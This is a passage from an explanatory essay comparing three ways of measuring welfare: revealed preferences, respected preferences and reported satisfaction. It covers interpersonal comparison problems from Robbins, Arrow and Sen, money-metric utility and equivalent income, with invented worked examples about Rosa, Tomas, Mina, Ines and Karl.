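# Measuring welfare by revealed preferences, respected preferences or subjective utility, and comparing it between people

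## Three measures of welfare and the problem of comparing people

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Economists and philosophers try to measure it because many public questions depend on it, such as which patients a health service should treat first, who should pay a new tax, and whether a country is doing better than it was twenty years ago. They disagree about what a measure should track. Some infer welfare from people's choices, or revealed preferences. Others use a person's own considered ranking of possible lives, or respected preferences. A third group asks people how happy or satisfied they are, in order to measure a mental state that economists sometimes call subjective utility. The disagreement now also matters to AI developers, who train models on the stated preferences of many people. Any method of combining those preferences gives each person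 some weight, even if nobody chose that weight.

Three invented people show how far apart the measures can come.

| | Income (thousands) | Health | Would give up for full health (thousands) | Reported satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 40 | Poor | 20 | 8 |
| Tomas | 30 | Poor, same condition as Rosa | 3 | 5 |
| Mina | 24 | Full | – | 7 |

A different person is worst off under each measure. Mina is worst off in what she can buy, which is what measures built on market choices tend to end up judging. Rosa is worst off when people are judged by their own rankings of income and health together, the idea behind a measure called equivalent income. She would give up half her income to be rid of an illness that Tomas barely minds. Tomas is worst off in satisfaction. A government with money to help one of the three has all the facts in the table, but it still has to decide which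 facts count as welfare, and then how to compare one person's welfare with another's.

### What welfare is and what a measure records

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well-Being* traces this division to Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, which is the simplest, only the intensity and duration of the feelings matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* tests this version with a thought experiment in which a soul chooses between eighty years of rich human life and the life of an oyster, which feels only very faint pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. If Bentham was right, a long enough oyster life would be better than the human one. Many people say they would refuse the oyster's life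 however long it lasted, though some accept the conclusion.

Preference-satisfaction theorists hold that a person's life goes better the more they get what they prefer. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, explain why the theory uses preferences rather than counting satisfied desires. If someone badly wants a good job and mildly wants a bicycle, getting either one satisfies one desire, but the job clearly does more for them. Ranking the job above the bicycle captures this difference. But preferences can also rest on mistakes. A man who wrongly believes he must leave home at six to catch a seven o'clock train will prefer to leave at six, though nobody thinks the extra wait is good for him. Most defenders of the theory therefore count only the preferences a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and their preferences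 were consistent, and only those that concern the person's own life.

Objective-list theorists hold that certain goods, such as understanding, accomplishment and close relationships, improve a person's life whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

One measure of welfare can serve several theories, because a measure is a procedure for producing numbers, while a theory is a claim about what welfare consists in. *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* separates two uses of the same survey answer, as evidence of how far someone has realised their preferences and as evidence of the quality of their mental states. Rosa's 8 out of 10 might be good evidence of the quality of her mental states but poor evidence of how far she has realised her preferences.

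The gap also lets people use a measure while rejecting the matching theory of welfare. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that welfare is preference satisfaction, on the grounds that people often prefer things for other people's sake and that false beliefs lead them to prefer what is worse for them. They still think preferences can be good, if fallible, evidence of what benefits a person. This claim is more modest than the preference theorist's, but it requires someone to show that the evidence is reliable in the case at hand, which the preference theorist doesn't have to do. Income likewise needs a defence only when someone treats it as welfare. Fleurbaey (2008), in *Individual well-being and social welfare*, notes that the theory of revealed preference gives no reason to treat the market value of a person's consumption as that person's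 well-being.

### Putting numbers on a ranking

A preference ordering is a person's ranking of options or lives from better to worse, with ties allowed. Economists often represent it with numbers called utilities, giving higher numbers to preferred options. If only the order of the numbers has meaning, the utility is ordinal. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 are then equivalent to scores of 100, 2 and 1, and it makes no sense to ask whether the first gap is larger than the second. If the sizes of the differences also have meaning, the utility is cardinal. Temperature scales are similar. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degrees of different sizes, but if the temperature rose more in the morning than in the afternoon on one scale, it also did on the other.

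Where could the extra information come from, if all we have is a person's preferences? The standard answer is gambles. Suppose Ines ranks three jobs: teaching first, office work second, night shifts last. Give teaching a utility of 1 and night shifts a utility of 0. Now offer her a choice between office work for certain and a gamble that yields teaching with probability *p* and night shifts otherwise. At a low *p* she takes the office job, at a high one she takes the gamble, and somewhere in between she is indifferent. If that point is *p* = 0.8, then office work gets the gamble's expected utility:

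0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

This is a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, named after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. If her preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, she will always prefer the gamble with the higher expected utility on this scale. The step from night shifts to office work (0.8) is four times the step from office work to teaching (0.2). The zero and the unit are arbitrary, and changing them doesn't affect this ratio. If we had set night shifts at 10 and teaching at 60, office work would be at 50, and the steps would be 40 and 10.

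Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, distinguish ordinal preferences, which rank bundles of income, health and so on, from lottery preferences, which rank probability distributions over those bundles. Lottery preferences add information because two people who rank every bundle the same way can still rank the lotteries differently.

It is less clear what the added information measures. Ines may have held out for a probability of 0.8 because office work is nearly as good for her as teaching, or because she hates taking chances with her livelihood. Bernoulli's hypothesis is the claim that ratios of these utility differences are also ratios of welfare differences. Greaves and Lederman report that the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark have contested it, while the philosopher John Broome and Greaves herself have defended it. Even if the hypothesis is true, it applies to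 only one person at a time. Karl, asked about the same jobs, would have his own 0 and 1, and nothing in either person's choices establishes that his 1 is the same level of welfare as hers.

### Levels and units

Comparisons between people come in two kinds. A level comparison is about whether one person is better off than another. For instance, almost anyone alive now in a rich country is better off than the average slave in ancient Rome. A unit comparison is about whether one person's gain or loss is larger than another's. Greaves and Lederman give the example of a man who donates five dollars to a malaria charity because he believes the child who gets a mosquito net will gain far more than he loses. He can be right about that without deciding which of them is better off overall.

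Different principles of distribution require different comparisons between people. Maximin ("help the worst off") judges each policy by the welfare of whoever does worst under it, so it requires comparable levels of welfare. Utilitarianism ("maximise the total") weighs gains against losses, so it requires comparable units. Suppose a town can fund either a clinic or a bus line, and only Ines and Karl are affected. The clinic would give Ines a utility of 9 and Karl 3, and the bus line would give Ines 4 and Karl 6. The table starts with these numbers and then changes the scales.

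| Scales | Clinic (Ines, Karl) | Bus line (Ines, Karl) | Higher total | Better for the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9, 3 | 4, 6 | Clinic, 12 to 10 | Bus line, 4 to 3 |
| Karl's numbers tripled | 9, 9 | 4, 18 | Bus line, 22 to 18 | Clinic, 9 to 4 |
| 10 added to Karl's numbers | 9, 13 | 4, 16 | Clinic, 22 to 20 | Clinic, 9 to 4 |
| For both people, 3, 4, 6, 9 become 1, 4, 6, 7 | 7, 1 | 4, 6 | Bus line, 10 to 8 | Bus line, 4 to 1 |

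Tripling Karl's numbers reverses which option has the higher total, but it doesn't change his preferences. He still prefers the bus line and would accept and refuse the same gambles, because the unit of a von Neumann-Morgenstern scale is arbitrary. Even complete knowledge of both people's preferences, with no other information, gives no reason to use the first row rather than the second.

Adding 10 to Karl's numbers doesn't change the ranking of totals, since both totals rise by the same amount. But it reverses the verdict about the worst off, because Karl is no longer the worse-off person. So the utilitarian needs a common unit but not a common zero. The last row stretches and squeezes both people's scales in the same way, which preserves every fact about who is better off than whom. Maximin therefore still favours the bus line, but the ranking of totals reverses. The Stanford Encyclopedia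 of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out these requirements formally, by specifying which changes of scale leave the information unchanged and then requiring that the social verdict stay the same under them. Some rules need more information than either utilitarianism or maximin. A common form of prioritarianism, which adds up welfare after giving extra weight to people who have little, needs both a shared unit and a shared zero.

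Preference theories of welfare have particular trouble comparing welfare between people, because they start from a separate ranking for each person and nothing in those rankings links one person to another. Hedonists can at least look for similar brain states, and objective-list theorists can compare circumstances. Some preference theorists try to make the link with extended preferences, which rank being one person in one situation against being another person in another situation.

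### Robbins, Arrow and Sen

Economists once made such comparisons freely, and a standard argument for redistribution relied on them. They reasoned that the more a person has of anything, the less they value a little more of it, and that the same goes for income as a whole. An extra pound is therefore worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving it from the first to the second raises total welfare, as long as production does not suffer. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, the British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) rejected the step from one person's valuations to a comparison between rich and poor. He argued that diminishing marginal utility describes how one person ranks successive uses of their own money, and does not justify comparing that person's satisfaction with somebody else's.

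Robbins supported this by contrasting two disagreements. If you and I dispute whether A prefers one good to another at given prices, we can ask A or watch what A buys. But if we dispute whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking them won't settle it, since each may claim the greater satisfaction, and no observation will settle it either. Robbins concluded: "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people." He imagined a visitor who insists that members of his own caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. Robbins wrote that we might find the claim hateful but could not show it to be false.

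Robbins thought it convenient for public finance to assume that people in similar circumstances have equal capacities for satisfaction, and he believed that modern societies built on any other assumption would be unstable. He did not want people to stop making such comparisons, but he objected to economists presenting this ethical convention as a finding. In a later comment on the economist Roy Harrod, reprinted in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins 1997), he described the practical implications of their differences as "very slender".

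The consequences for economics were large. From the 1940s, a "new welfare economics" tried to rely only on the Pareto criterion, which counts a change as an improvement if it benefits someone and harms nobody. But almost every real policy harms somebody, and the criterion can't be used to judge those policies. Under a looser version, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Greaves and Lederman object that this version implicitly compares people's welfare, since it effectively treats an extra dollar as worth the same to everyone, rich or poor.

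In his impossibility theorem of 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based on individual rankings alone can turn every possible set of rankings of three or more options into a consistent social ranking while meeting three conditions. The rule must follow unanimous preferences, its ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and there must be no dictator, a person whose preferences always prevail. Majority voting, for example, can produce an inconsistent ranking. If one voter ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

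Sen attributed much of the problem to how little information Arrow allowed. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999), his Nobel lecture, reports that the impossibility remains if each person's utility is cardinal but comparisons between people are still forbidden. Allowing comparisons of utility levels, even purely ordinal ones, is enough to escape it, because maximin then satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions. If units of utility are comparable, the utilitarian total satisfies them too. This is why the gambles in the earlier example help describe Ines but don't help settle the matter between Ines and Karl.

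Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, stresses that one can also avoid the problem without comparing people, by dropping the requirement that the ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count does this by giving each option points for its place on every ballot. As a result, the order of two options can change even though nobody has changed their mind about them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with fifteen voters and four options, option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. One voter then rearranges a ballot, still placing x above z, and x beats z by 52 to 51. Baccelli argues that such rules bring in comparisons between people in another way, and that the old belief that social choice needs comparisons is right once suitably revised.

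Roberts (2006) finds in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even when both levels and differences of welfare can be compared between people, workable social choice rules must ignore a range of distributional questions.

All this shows what comparisons between people would be useful for, but it does not answer Robbins, who doubted that we could make them. Sen replies that Robbins demands too much precision. Few people hesitate to say that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, and they don't need an exact exchange rate between one Roman's utility and another's to say so. Such rough comparisons are often enough to rank policies. Sen also points out that Robbins considered only mental states, but we could compare people's resources or opportunities instead. Sen seems right about Nero, but that case is easy.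 The case of Rosa and Tomas is closer, and a rough comparison may well not be precise enough to settle it.

Adler and Decancq start instead from what they call the Same History Principle: two people with the same attributes (income, health and whatever else matters) and the same preferences are equally well off. This principle also lets them make unit comparisons. Suppose it makes sense to say that Stacey would gain more from one change than from another, and suppose Thom's attributes and preferences before and after a change of his own match those Stacey would have before and after the second change. Then it also makes sense to say that Stacey would gain more from the first change than Thom gains from his. Robbins could reply that two people alike in all these respects might still feel different amounts of satisfaction. That reply has force if welfare is a feeling, but much less if welfare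 depends only on circumstances and preferences, because the two people have the same of both. The principle alone cannot rank Rosa and Tomas, who share an illness but have different incomes and put very different values on being well.

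## Revealed preferences: reading welfare from choices

To rank people like Rosa and Tomas by their own preferences, we first have to find out what those preferences are. Economists have usually looked for them in people's choices. If Ines buys a bicycle when she could have had a bus pass for the same money, they infer that the bicycle is better for her. The inference has three premises:

- People choose what they prefer from the options they have.
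- An observer can work out people's preferences from their choices.
- What people prefer is better for them.

Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, calls this the received view in welfare economics and suspects that its only real attraction may be ease of measurement, since choices can be observed. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes another attraction, which is that economists who defer to people's choices avoid imposing their own ideas about how others should live. They can defer because they value people's autonomy or doubt that outsiders know better, even if they don't believe that welfare consists in getting what one prefers.

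### Two budgets and two purchases

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to rebuild the theory of consumer demand from purchases instead of utility, which many economists then thought impossible to measure. Shoppers who buy one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveal a preference for the first. Samuelson required that they not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion, a consistency condition now called the weak axiom of revealed preference.

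Suppose Ines spends £10 a week on apples and bread. In the second week apples cost more and bread costs less. The table gives two versions of what she might do.

| | Bag of apples | Loaf of bread | What Ines buys for £10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 bags, 4 loaves |
| Week 2, version A | £2 | £1 | 1 bag, 8 loaves |
| Week 2, version B | £2 | £1 | 4 bags, 2 loaves |

In version A her purchases are consistent. In week 2 she could have bought the week 1 basket again for only £8, but she took more bread instead, which reveals a preference for the new basket. Her week 1 choice does not contradict this, because the new basket would have cost £17 then. In version B, each basket would have cost £8 in the week she bought the other. She reveals a preference for the first basket in week 1 and for the second in week 2, and no stable ranking in which more is better fits both choices.

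In *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) describe how others extended the test. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker ruled out longer cycles, in which a shopper reveals a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed that if a finite set of purchases passes a slightly relaxed version of this test, one can always construct a utility function that the shopper might have been maximising. The research programme had begun as an attempt to get rid of utility, but it ended up supplying tools for deriving utility from choices.

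Passing the test doesn't show that the ranking reflects the shopper's own welfare. Ines's purchases would be just as consistent if she were shopping for her father. Households raise a similar problem. Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that economists traditionally treated a household as a single consumer, and that real households often fail the tests this implies. Newer models treat a household as several people who bargain with each other, each with their own preferences. If those models are right, a household's purchases may partly reflect who has the most say at home, which is a poor guide to how well each member is doing.

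### Mistaken beliefs

We can't infer a preference from a choice unless we know what the person believed. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, illustrates this with Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who inferred that Sam likes eating wasabi this way would predict Sam's later choices badly. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* points out that people can also prefer one option and choose another because they are wrong about which options they have. For example, a diner who would rather have soup may order salad because he thinks the soup has run out.

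The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued for decades that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so people with the same preferences can choose differently. Two investors who both want high returns will buy different shares if they expect different companies to do best. With suitable assumptions about belief, we could make almost any choice fit almost any preference. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) concluded that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference.

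That seems too strong for familiar goods. People who buy the same bread every week know what they are getting, and standard models of consumer choice assume that shoppers have the relevant information. When that assumption is doubtful, an economist can ask people what they believe or offer them bets. But a bet reveals a belief only if the person wants to win it, so the economist must first assume something about the person's preferences. The inference from choices to preferences is weakest for rare and complicated purchases, such as pensions and medical treatment, which often matter more to a person's welfare than groceries do.

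Some economists and philosophers reply that a preference, in economics, is just a pattern in what someone chooses. They favor this definition partly because economists then need no theory of what goes on in people's heads. Beck answers that we can get the same advantage by treating preferences as mental states and defining them by what they do, without specifying how the brain produces them. He also reports a standard objection, that a preference cannot explain a choice if the two are the same thing. For measuring welfare, the definition has the further problem that it makes it trivially true that people choose what they prefer, but removes the reason for thinking that what they prefer is good for them. If "Sam prefers wasabi" means only that Sam would pick it in those circumstances, it is no evidence that Sam benefits.

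### Promises and duties

People sometimes knowingly accept less welfare than they could have had because of a duty or a principle, which Sen calls commitment. In an example that Fanciullo takes from Hausman, Jill drinks water with dinner because she promised her husband that she would stay sober. We can naturally say either that she prefers wine but drinks water because of the promise, or that, given the promise, she prefers water.

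The inference from choice to welfare fails under either description of Jill's preferences. If her preferences include only what attracts her, she has chosen something she does not prefer. If they include everything that moved her, she has chosen what she prefers, but we have no reason to think the water is better for her. Fanciullo concludes that "preference" has two senses, one closely tied to choice and the other to welfare, and that the received view works only by switching between the two.

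Better information would not solve this problem, because someone who takes on a harm to spare another person may understand the situation perfectly and have consistent preferences. The problem probably makes little difference to an analysis of what Ines spends on apples, but it could badly distort one that treated the hours people spend caring for sick parents as evidence of what the carers enjoy or benefit from.

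### Choices that change with the default

Suppose Karl's employer lets him put 0%, 5% or 10% of his pay into a pension. If the default on the form is 0%, Karl keeps it. If the default is 5%, he keeps that too, and if it is 10%, he changes it to 5%. His options and information are the same in the first two cases, but he ends up with different savings rates. Behavioural economists have collected many examples of people whose choices depend on presentation details that seem irrelevant to their welfare.

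The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to measure welfare from such choices. As Thoma explains it, they record each choice together with the conditions in which the person made it, such as which option was the default. They then discard choices that are clearly mistakes. From the rest, they judge one option better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If someone's choices are all consistent, this rule gives the same results as ordinary revealed preference.

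Suppose Karl never picks 10% when a lower rate is on offer. Then the rule ranks both lower rates above 10% for him. It does not rank saving nothing against saving 5%, because he sometimes chooses each when the other is available. Bernheim and Rangel accept this gap and think economists should not try to fill it. But an employer deciding whether to set the form's default to nothing or 5% needs this comparison.

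In other cases the rule gives a range. If Ines would pay £40 for a cycling course under one description and £70 under another, she gains by getting it for £30 and loses by paying £90, but the rule doesn't settle whether she gains or loses at £50. The more a person's choices vary, the wider the range. Bernheim has conceded that his approach may not distinguish well between options when inconsistent choices are very common.

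Discarding mistaken choices can narrow the gap. In later work, Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake if the person had the information needed to understand the options but misunderstood them, and would otherwise have chosen differently. Karl may have kept the default of saving nothing because he overlooked a line on the form saying that his employer matches his savings. A short factual quiz could reveal this, and if that choice is discarded, saving 5% ranks above saving nothing. If Karl understood everything and still followed the default both times, the gap remains. The rule also does not address commitment, because even if Jill refused wine in every setting, her reason would still be her promise.

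### The inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists want to fill the gaps. They suppose that people have consistent "latent" preferences, and try to recover them by removing the distortion caused by biases. Thoma describes how Han Bleichrodt and colleagues do this for choices under risk. They fit a psychological model to a person's choices, treat the person's extra aversion to losses and misweighting of probabilities as biases, and work out what the person would choose without them.

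Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this approach presupposes a rational agent inside each person, who has consistent preferences but must act through a faulty psychological shell. They see no general reason to believe that such an agent exists. Karl may have no settled view about pensions behind his response to the form, in which case the economist has no underlying preference to recover.

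Thoma develops the objection into a dilemma. If latent preferences are actual states of mind, then everyone whose choices are inconsistent must be acting against their own better judgement, which is hard to believe of most framing effects. If they are only the preferences a person would have under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what that person wants now. For example, even if a person would have no wish to read or learn if they knew everything, we could not infer from this whether reading is good for them in their present ignorance.

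Sugden's own remedy is to measure opportunities instead of preferences. A person's position improves when they keep every option they had and gain at least one more. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, points out that this criterion can't compare two sets of options unless one contains the other. A policy that closes a bus route and opens a clinic removes some options and adds others, so the criterion doesn't rank it. Attempts to extend the comparison by measuring how varied the options are tend to require information about people's preferences.

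Sugden makes the same criticism of Bernheim and Rangel, but Thoma thinks their rule survives it if we accept that people often construct preferences at the moment of choice, out of more basic attitudes towards things like security, money and free time. Welfare then depends on those basic attitudes, and choices are evidence of them. This answers the objection about the inner agent, since Karl's basic attitudes need not produce a complete ranking of pension plans. It also means giving up the idea that preferences themselves determine what is good for a person.

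Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, sees no need to give that up, because the basic attitudes can themselves count as preferences. On his view, welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, which are those a person can form with accurate information and careful judgement. They need not be what someone with complete knowledge and unlimited intelligence would want, and they can be somewhat inconsistent. Fumagalli argues that the view does not require an inner agent, because we can check whether a preference is informed and reasonably consistent without assuming anything about the psychological process that produced it. Researchers can also use evidence other than choices, such as eye-tracking data on whether people looked at all the options. In experiments, people who choose A over B, B over C and C over A are often willing to revise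 their choices once they notice the inconsistency.

This is a good answer to the claim that informed preferences must belong to a hidden self, but a weaker one to the worry that a person may have several equally informed preferences. People who revise circular choices show that they care about consistency, but they could have broken the circle at more than one point. Karl could likewise settle on either savings rate and be both consistent and well informed. Fumagalli accepts that reconstructing preferences usually requires value judgements about welfare, but replies that any theory of welfare requires them.

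### From a ranking to an amount of money

Even a complete and reliable ranking for each person would not show who is worse off. To make that comparison, economists often convert rankings into money. A person's money-metric utility is the least income that would make them as well off as they are, by their own ranking, at fixed reference prices. Analysts commonly use it to judge reforms, taking the prices from before or after the reform as the reference.

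Suppose Ines now spends £16 a week on 8 bags of apples and 2 loaves, at £1 a bag and £4 a loaf. To calculate her money-metric utility at reference prices of £1 for each, we go through three steps:

1. Find all the baskets that Ines ranks at least as high as her own. Say that these include one with 4 bags and 4 loaves, which she finds exactly as good.
2. Work out what each basket would cost at the reference prices. Her own would cost £10, and the one with 4 of each would cost £8.
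3. Take the lowest cost. If no other basket as good as hers costs less than £8, her money-metric utility is £8.

The result is different if we use the prices she actually pays. No basket costing less than £16 can then be as good as hers, because she would have bought it and spent the change on more goods. Her money-metric utility is therefore £16, the same as her income. More generally, Adler and Decancq state that the measure equals ordinary income if only market goods count and the reference prices are market prices. Mina therefore comes out worst off, because she has the lowest income of the three.

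The choice of reference prices can decide who is worse off. Suppose Karl cares only about apples and spends £10 on 10 bags. At market prices, Ines is better off, by £16 to £10. If everything is priced at £1, Karl is better off, by £10 to £8, because the lower bread price reduces the value of Ines's loaves. Their baskets and preferences are the same in both cases. Adler and Decancq reply that reference prices need not be arbitrary if an ethical theory supports them, but the comparison then rests on that theory as well as on people's choices.

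Purchases can also fail to show how much people value their health. Rosa would give up 20 thousand a year for full health, but she has no way to buy it. Tomas would give up only 3 thousand, yet he could buy exactly the same things as she does. Some market choices do involve health, such as accepting higher pay for dangerous work. From these we can learn how people trade money against small risks, but little about what it is worth to Rosa to be rid of an illness she already has. We could include health in the money metric by giving it a reference price, but there is no market price to start from, whereas equivalent income needs no price for health.

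### Adding the amounts up

Money-metric utility expresses each person's welfare in pounds, so it can be added up across people. Samuelson, who named the measure in 1974, warned in the same essay that seeing an ethical case for maximising the sum would be an "illogical perversion". Schlee and Khan (2020), in *Money-Metrics in Applied Welfare Analysis*, quote the warning and prove a result that helps to explain it. If the reference prices are those of a competitive market in equilibrium, the market's allocation already maximises the sum, whether the market started from equal shares or from one person owning nearly everything.

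Blackorby and Donaldson (1988), in *Money metric utility*, found a more specific problem: the sum can fall when a richer person gives goods to a poorer one, even if they have the same preferences. For example, suppose two people eat bread and cheese, each costing £1 a portion at the reference prices. Both want half a portion of cheese with each of their first six portions of bread, and two portions of cheese with each further portion of bread. Bread or cheese beyond these proportions is no use to them. The richer person gives the poorer one two portions of bread and two of cheese.

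| | Poorer person (bread, cheese) | Money metric | Richer person (bread, cheese) | Money metric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4, 2 | £6 | 12, 15 | £27 | £33 |
| After | 6, 4 | £9 | 10, 13 | £21 | £30 |

The poorer person gains £3 and the richer one loses £6, so the gift counts as a change for the worse when the two amounts are added. This happens because of how their diets change as they get richer. Blackorby and Donaldson proved that the money metric has the mathematical shape needed to avoid this problem at all prices only under a special condition. In standard cases, the condition is that purchases of every good change in a straight line as income rises, which isn't true of real spending. They concluded that welfare analysis based on money metrics is flawed, and Schlee and Khan report that economists gradually stopped using these metrics in applied work.

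In this case, giving the poorer person's pounds more than twice the weight would be enough to make the gift count as an improvement. But with other preferences, the loss can be any multiple of the gain, so no fixed weight is enough for every case. Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet drew the opposite conclusion to Blackorby and Donaldson. In their 2011 book *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, they keep the money metrics and treat the problem as an argument for maximin, or for leximin, which breaks ties by looking at the next worst off. Under maximin, the gift is an improvement because the lowest figure rises from £6 to £9.

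Bosmans, Decancq and Ooghe (2018), in *Who's afraid of aggregating money metrics?*, question both sides' assumption that a good measure must count every transfer from richer to poorer as an improvement. Some transfers waste resources. After the gift of bread and cheese, the poorer person has one portion of cheese that is no use without more bread, and the richer person has two. These three portions could be thrown away without making anyone worse off, and their value, £3, is exactly how much the total fell. If the richer person had given two portions of bread and only one of cheese, the poorer person would have gained just as much. Whether the original gift was still worthwhile depends on how much waste we will accept for the sake of equality, and reasonable people can disagree about that.

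In a sound reply to Blackorby and Donaldson, Bosmans and colleagues therefore require approval only for transfers that leave efficiency unchanged. They prove that a social ranking meets this requirement and four others if and only if it uses money metrics and never counts a more equal distribution of the same total as worse. These rankings range from the plain sum to ones arbitrarily close to maximin.

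However, one of the four other requirements already assumes a way of comparing people. It treats two people as equally well off if each finds what they have as good as a free choice from the same menu. For money metrics, that menu is every bundle a given income could buy at the reference prices. Robbins's doubt about comparing satisfactions applies here too. The theorem also doesn't specify the reference prices, and the ranking of Ines and Karl reverses when those prices change.

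## Respected preferences: judging a life by the person's own ranking

Rosa can't buy a cure for her illness, so no record of her purchases will show how much worse it makes her life. But she can compare a life with her present income and illness to one with less money and good health, and judge which is better for her. A measure based on respected preferences relies on considered judgements of this kind, even if the person can never choose between the lives.

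The economists Marc Fleurbaey, Erik Schokkaert and Koen Decancq have developed this idea over several papers. Income alone leaves out much of what people care about. An index that combines income with health, housing and so on needs weights, and whoever picks them risks imposing their own idea of a good life. *What good is happiness?* (Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq, 2008) argues that judging people by how satisfied they say they are doesn't respect their preferences either, even though it seems to avoid both problems.

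### Satisfaction and aspirations

In their model, a person's satisfaction depends on the life they lead, their ranking of lives, and their frame of reference, which includes their aspirations and the people they compare themselves with. Two people can therefore report the same satisfaction while leading very different lives, if the one with the better life also expects more. Survey answers also contain some noise, such as the respondent's mood that day or a feeling that they ought to sound cheerful.

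Their main example compares an average Icelander with an average person in Sierra Leone. The Icelander has been to university, lives on $36,510 a year and has a life expectancy of 81.5 years. The other person never went to school, lives on $806 a year and has a life expectancy of 41.8 years. Suppose each has got used to their circumstances and both are equally satisfied. Both may still strongly prefer the Icelander's life, with good reason. If so, anyone who concludes from their equal satisfaction that they are equally well off contradicts both people's own judgment. The equal satisfaction is an assumption, not a survey result, but the argument only requires that it be possible.

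The example is an instance of the same-preference principle. If two people rank lives the same way, and their ranking puts the first person's life above the second's, then the first person is better off. Adler and Decancq defend this principle on grounds of autonomy, since a planner who rated the second person as better off would override a view both people share about what makes a life go well. The principle is broader than the Same History Principle, which applies only to people who have both the same lives and the same preferences.

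Fleurbaey and colleagues treat pleasure, grief and anxiety as part of the life that a person ranks, alongside income and health. The person's ranking determines how much these feelings count. A widow, for example, might not want to be rid of her grief, because it reflects the value of what she lost. They leave out the further judgment "I am satisfied with my life", because it depends on aspirations as well as on the life itself.

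Sen objected that measures based only on rankings give two people with the same income, health and preferences the same score, even if one is ecstatic and the other miserable. Fleurbaey (2008) replies in *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach* that moods can be included among the things people rank, but it is then hard to say which moods to include. Sen tells a story about a rich man who is miserable because nobody, including his wife, likes his poems. In *Inequality, income, and well-being*, Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2013) doubt that this man has a claim to compensation. They think most people would count real psychiatric problems as a loss of welfare, but they leave open where to draw the line. The poet would presumably rather not be miserable, so anyone who leaves his misery out of the measure must have some reason other than respect for his preferences.

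One reason to judge a life by the person's own ranking rather than by their satisfaction is that people are responsible for their own aspirations. Decancq and colleagues imagine two people in the same job. One comes from a poor family, had little schooling and is glad of the work. The other has rich parents and a degree, and thinks he was entitled to something better. A government that tried to equalise satisfaction would take income from the first and give it to the second, which most people would find perverse. The philosophers John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin also held people responsible for their goals in life, so nobody could demand compensation for having expensive ones. Critics such as Richard Arneson, G. A. Cohen and John Roemer reply that people's preferences often come from their upbringing, which they did not choose.

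### Why having more of everything is not always better

The same-preference principle can't settle whether Rosa or Tomas is better off, because they rank lives differently. For such cases, we might try a dominance principle, under which anyone who has more of every good thing than someone else is better off, however the two rank lives. This principle conflicts with respect for preferences, even though it sounds modest.

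Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2013) explain the conflict in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Redistribution* with a diagram based on work by Brun and Tungodden. For a numerical version, suppose a life consists only of income and health, each scored from 0 to 10 and written as (income, health). Ines cares a lot about health and prefers (1, 8) to (5, 2). Karl cares more about income and prefers (4, 1) to (2, 9).

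| Comparison | Reason |
|---|---|
| Ines at (5, 2) is better off than Karl at (4, 1) | She has more of both |
| Karl at (4, 1) is better off than Karl at (2, 9) | He prefers it |
| Karl at (2, 9) is better off than Ines at (1, 8) | He has more of both |
| Ines at (1, 8) is better off than Ines at (5, 2) | She prefers it |

The last line leads back to the first, so Ines at (5, 2) would have to be better off than herself.

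Requiring the two people to agree doesn't help. Ines and Karl both want more income and more health, so they already agree about the first and third lines, and a rule that followed their agreement would produce the same cycle, as Fleurbaey and colleagues point out. This weakens the Iceland example, because much of its force comes from both people preferring the Icelander's life, and we can't always defer to such agreement. The same-preference principle covers the example only if the two people share a whole ranking, not just a preference between these two lives.

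Dominance and respect for preferences cannot both be kept in full. Fleurbaey would give up dominance, because he thinks people's preferences about their own lives matter more than their opinions about who is better off than whom. The economist Yves Sprumont has explored the opposite choice, keeping dominance and relaxing respect for preferences.

Fleurbaey and his co-authors then try to save as much of dominance as they can. Perhaps having more of everything makes someone better off only within a certain set of lives, such as lives in good health. To see how large the set could be, suppose it contained both (5, 2) and (1, 8). Ines prefers (1, 8). Karl must prefer (5, 2), since it is better than (4, 1) in both respects, and he already ranks (4, 1) above (2, 9), which is better than (1, 8) in both respects. Two people with the same life in the set must also be equally well off, because each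 has at least as much of everything as the other. We then get another circle:

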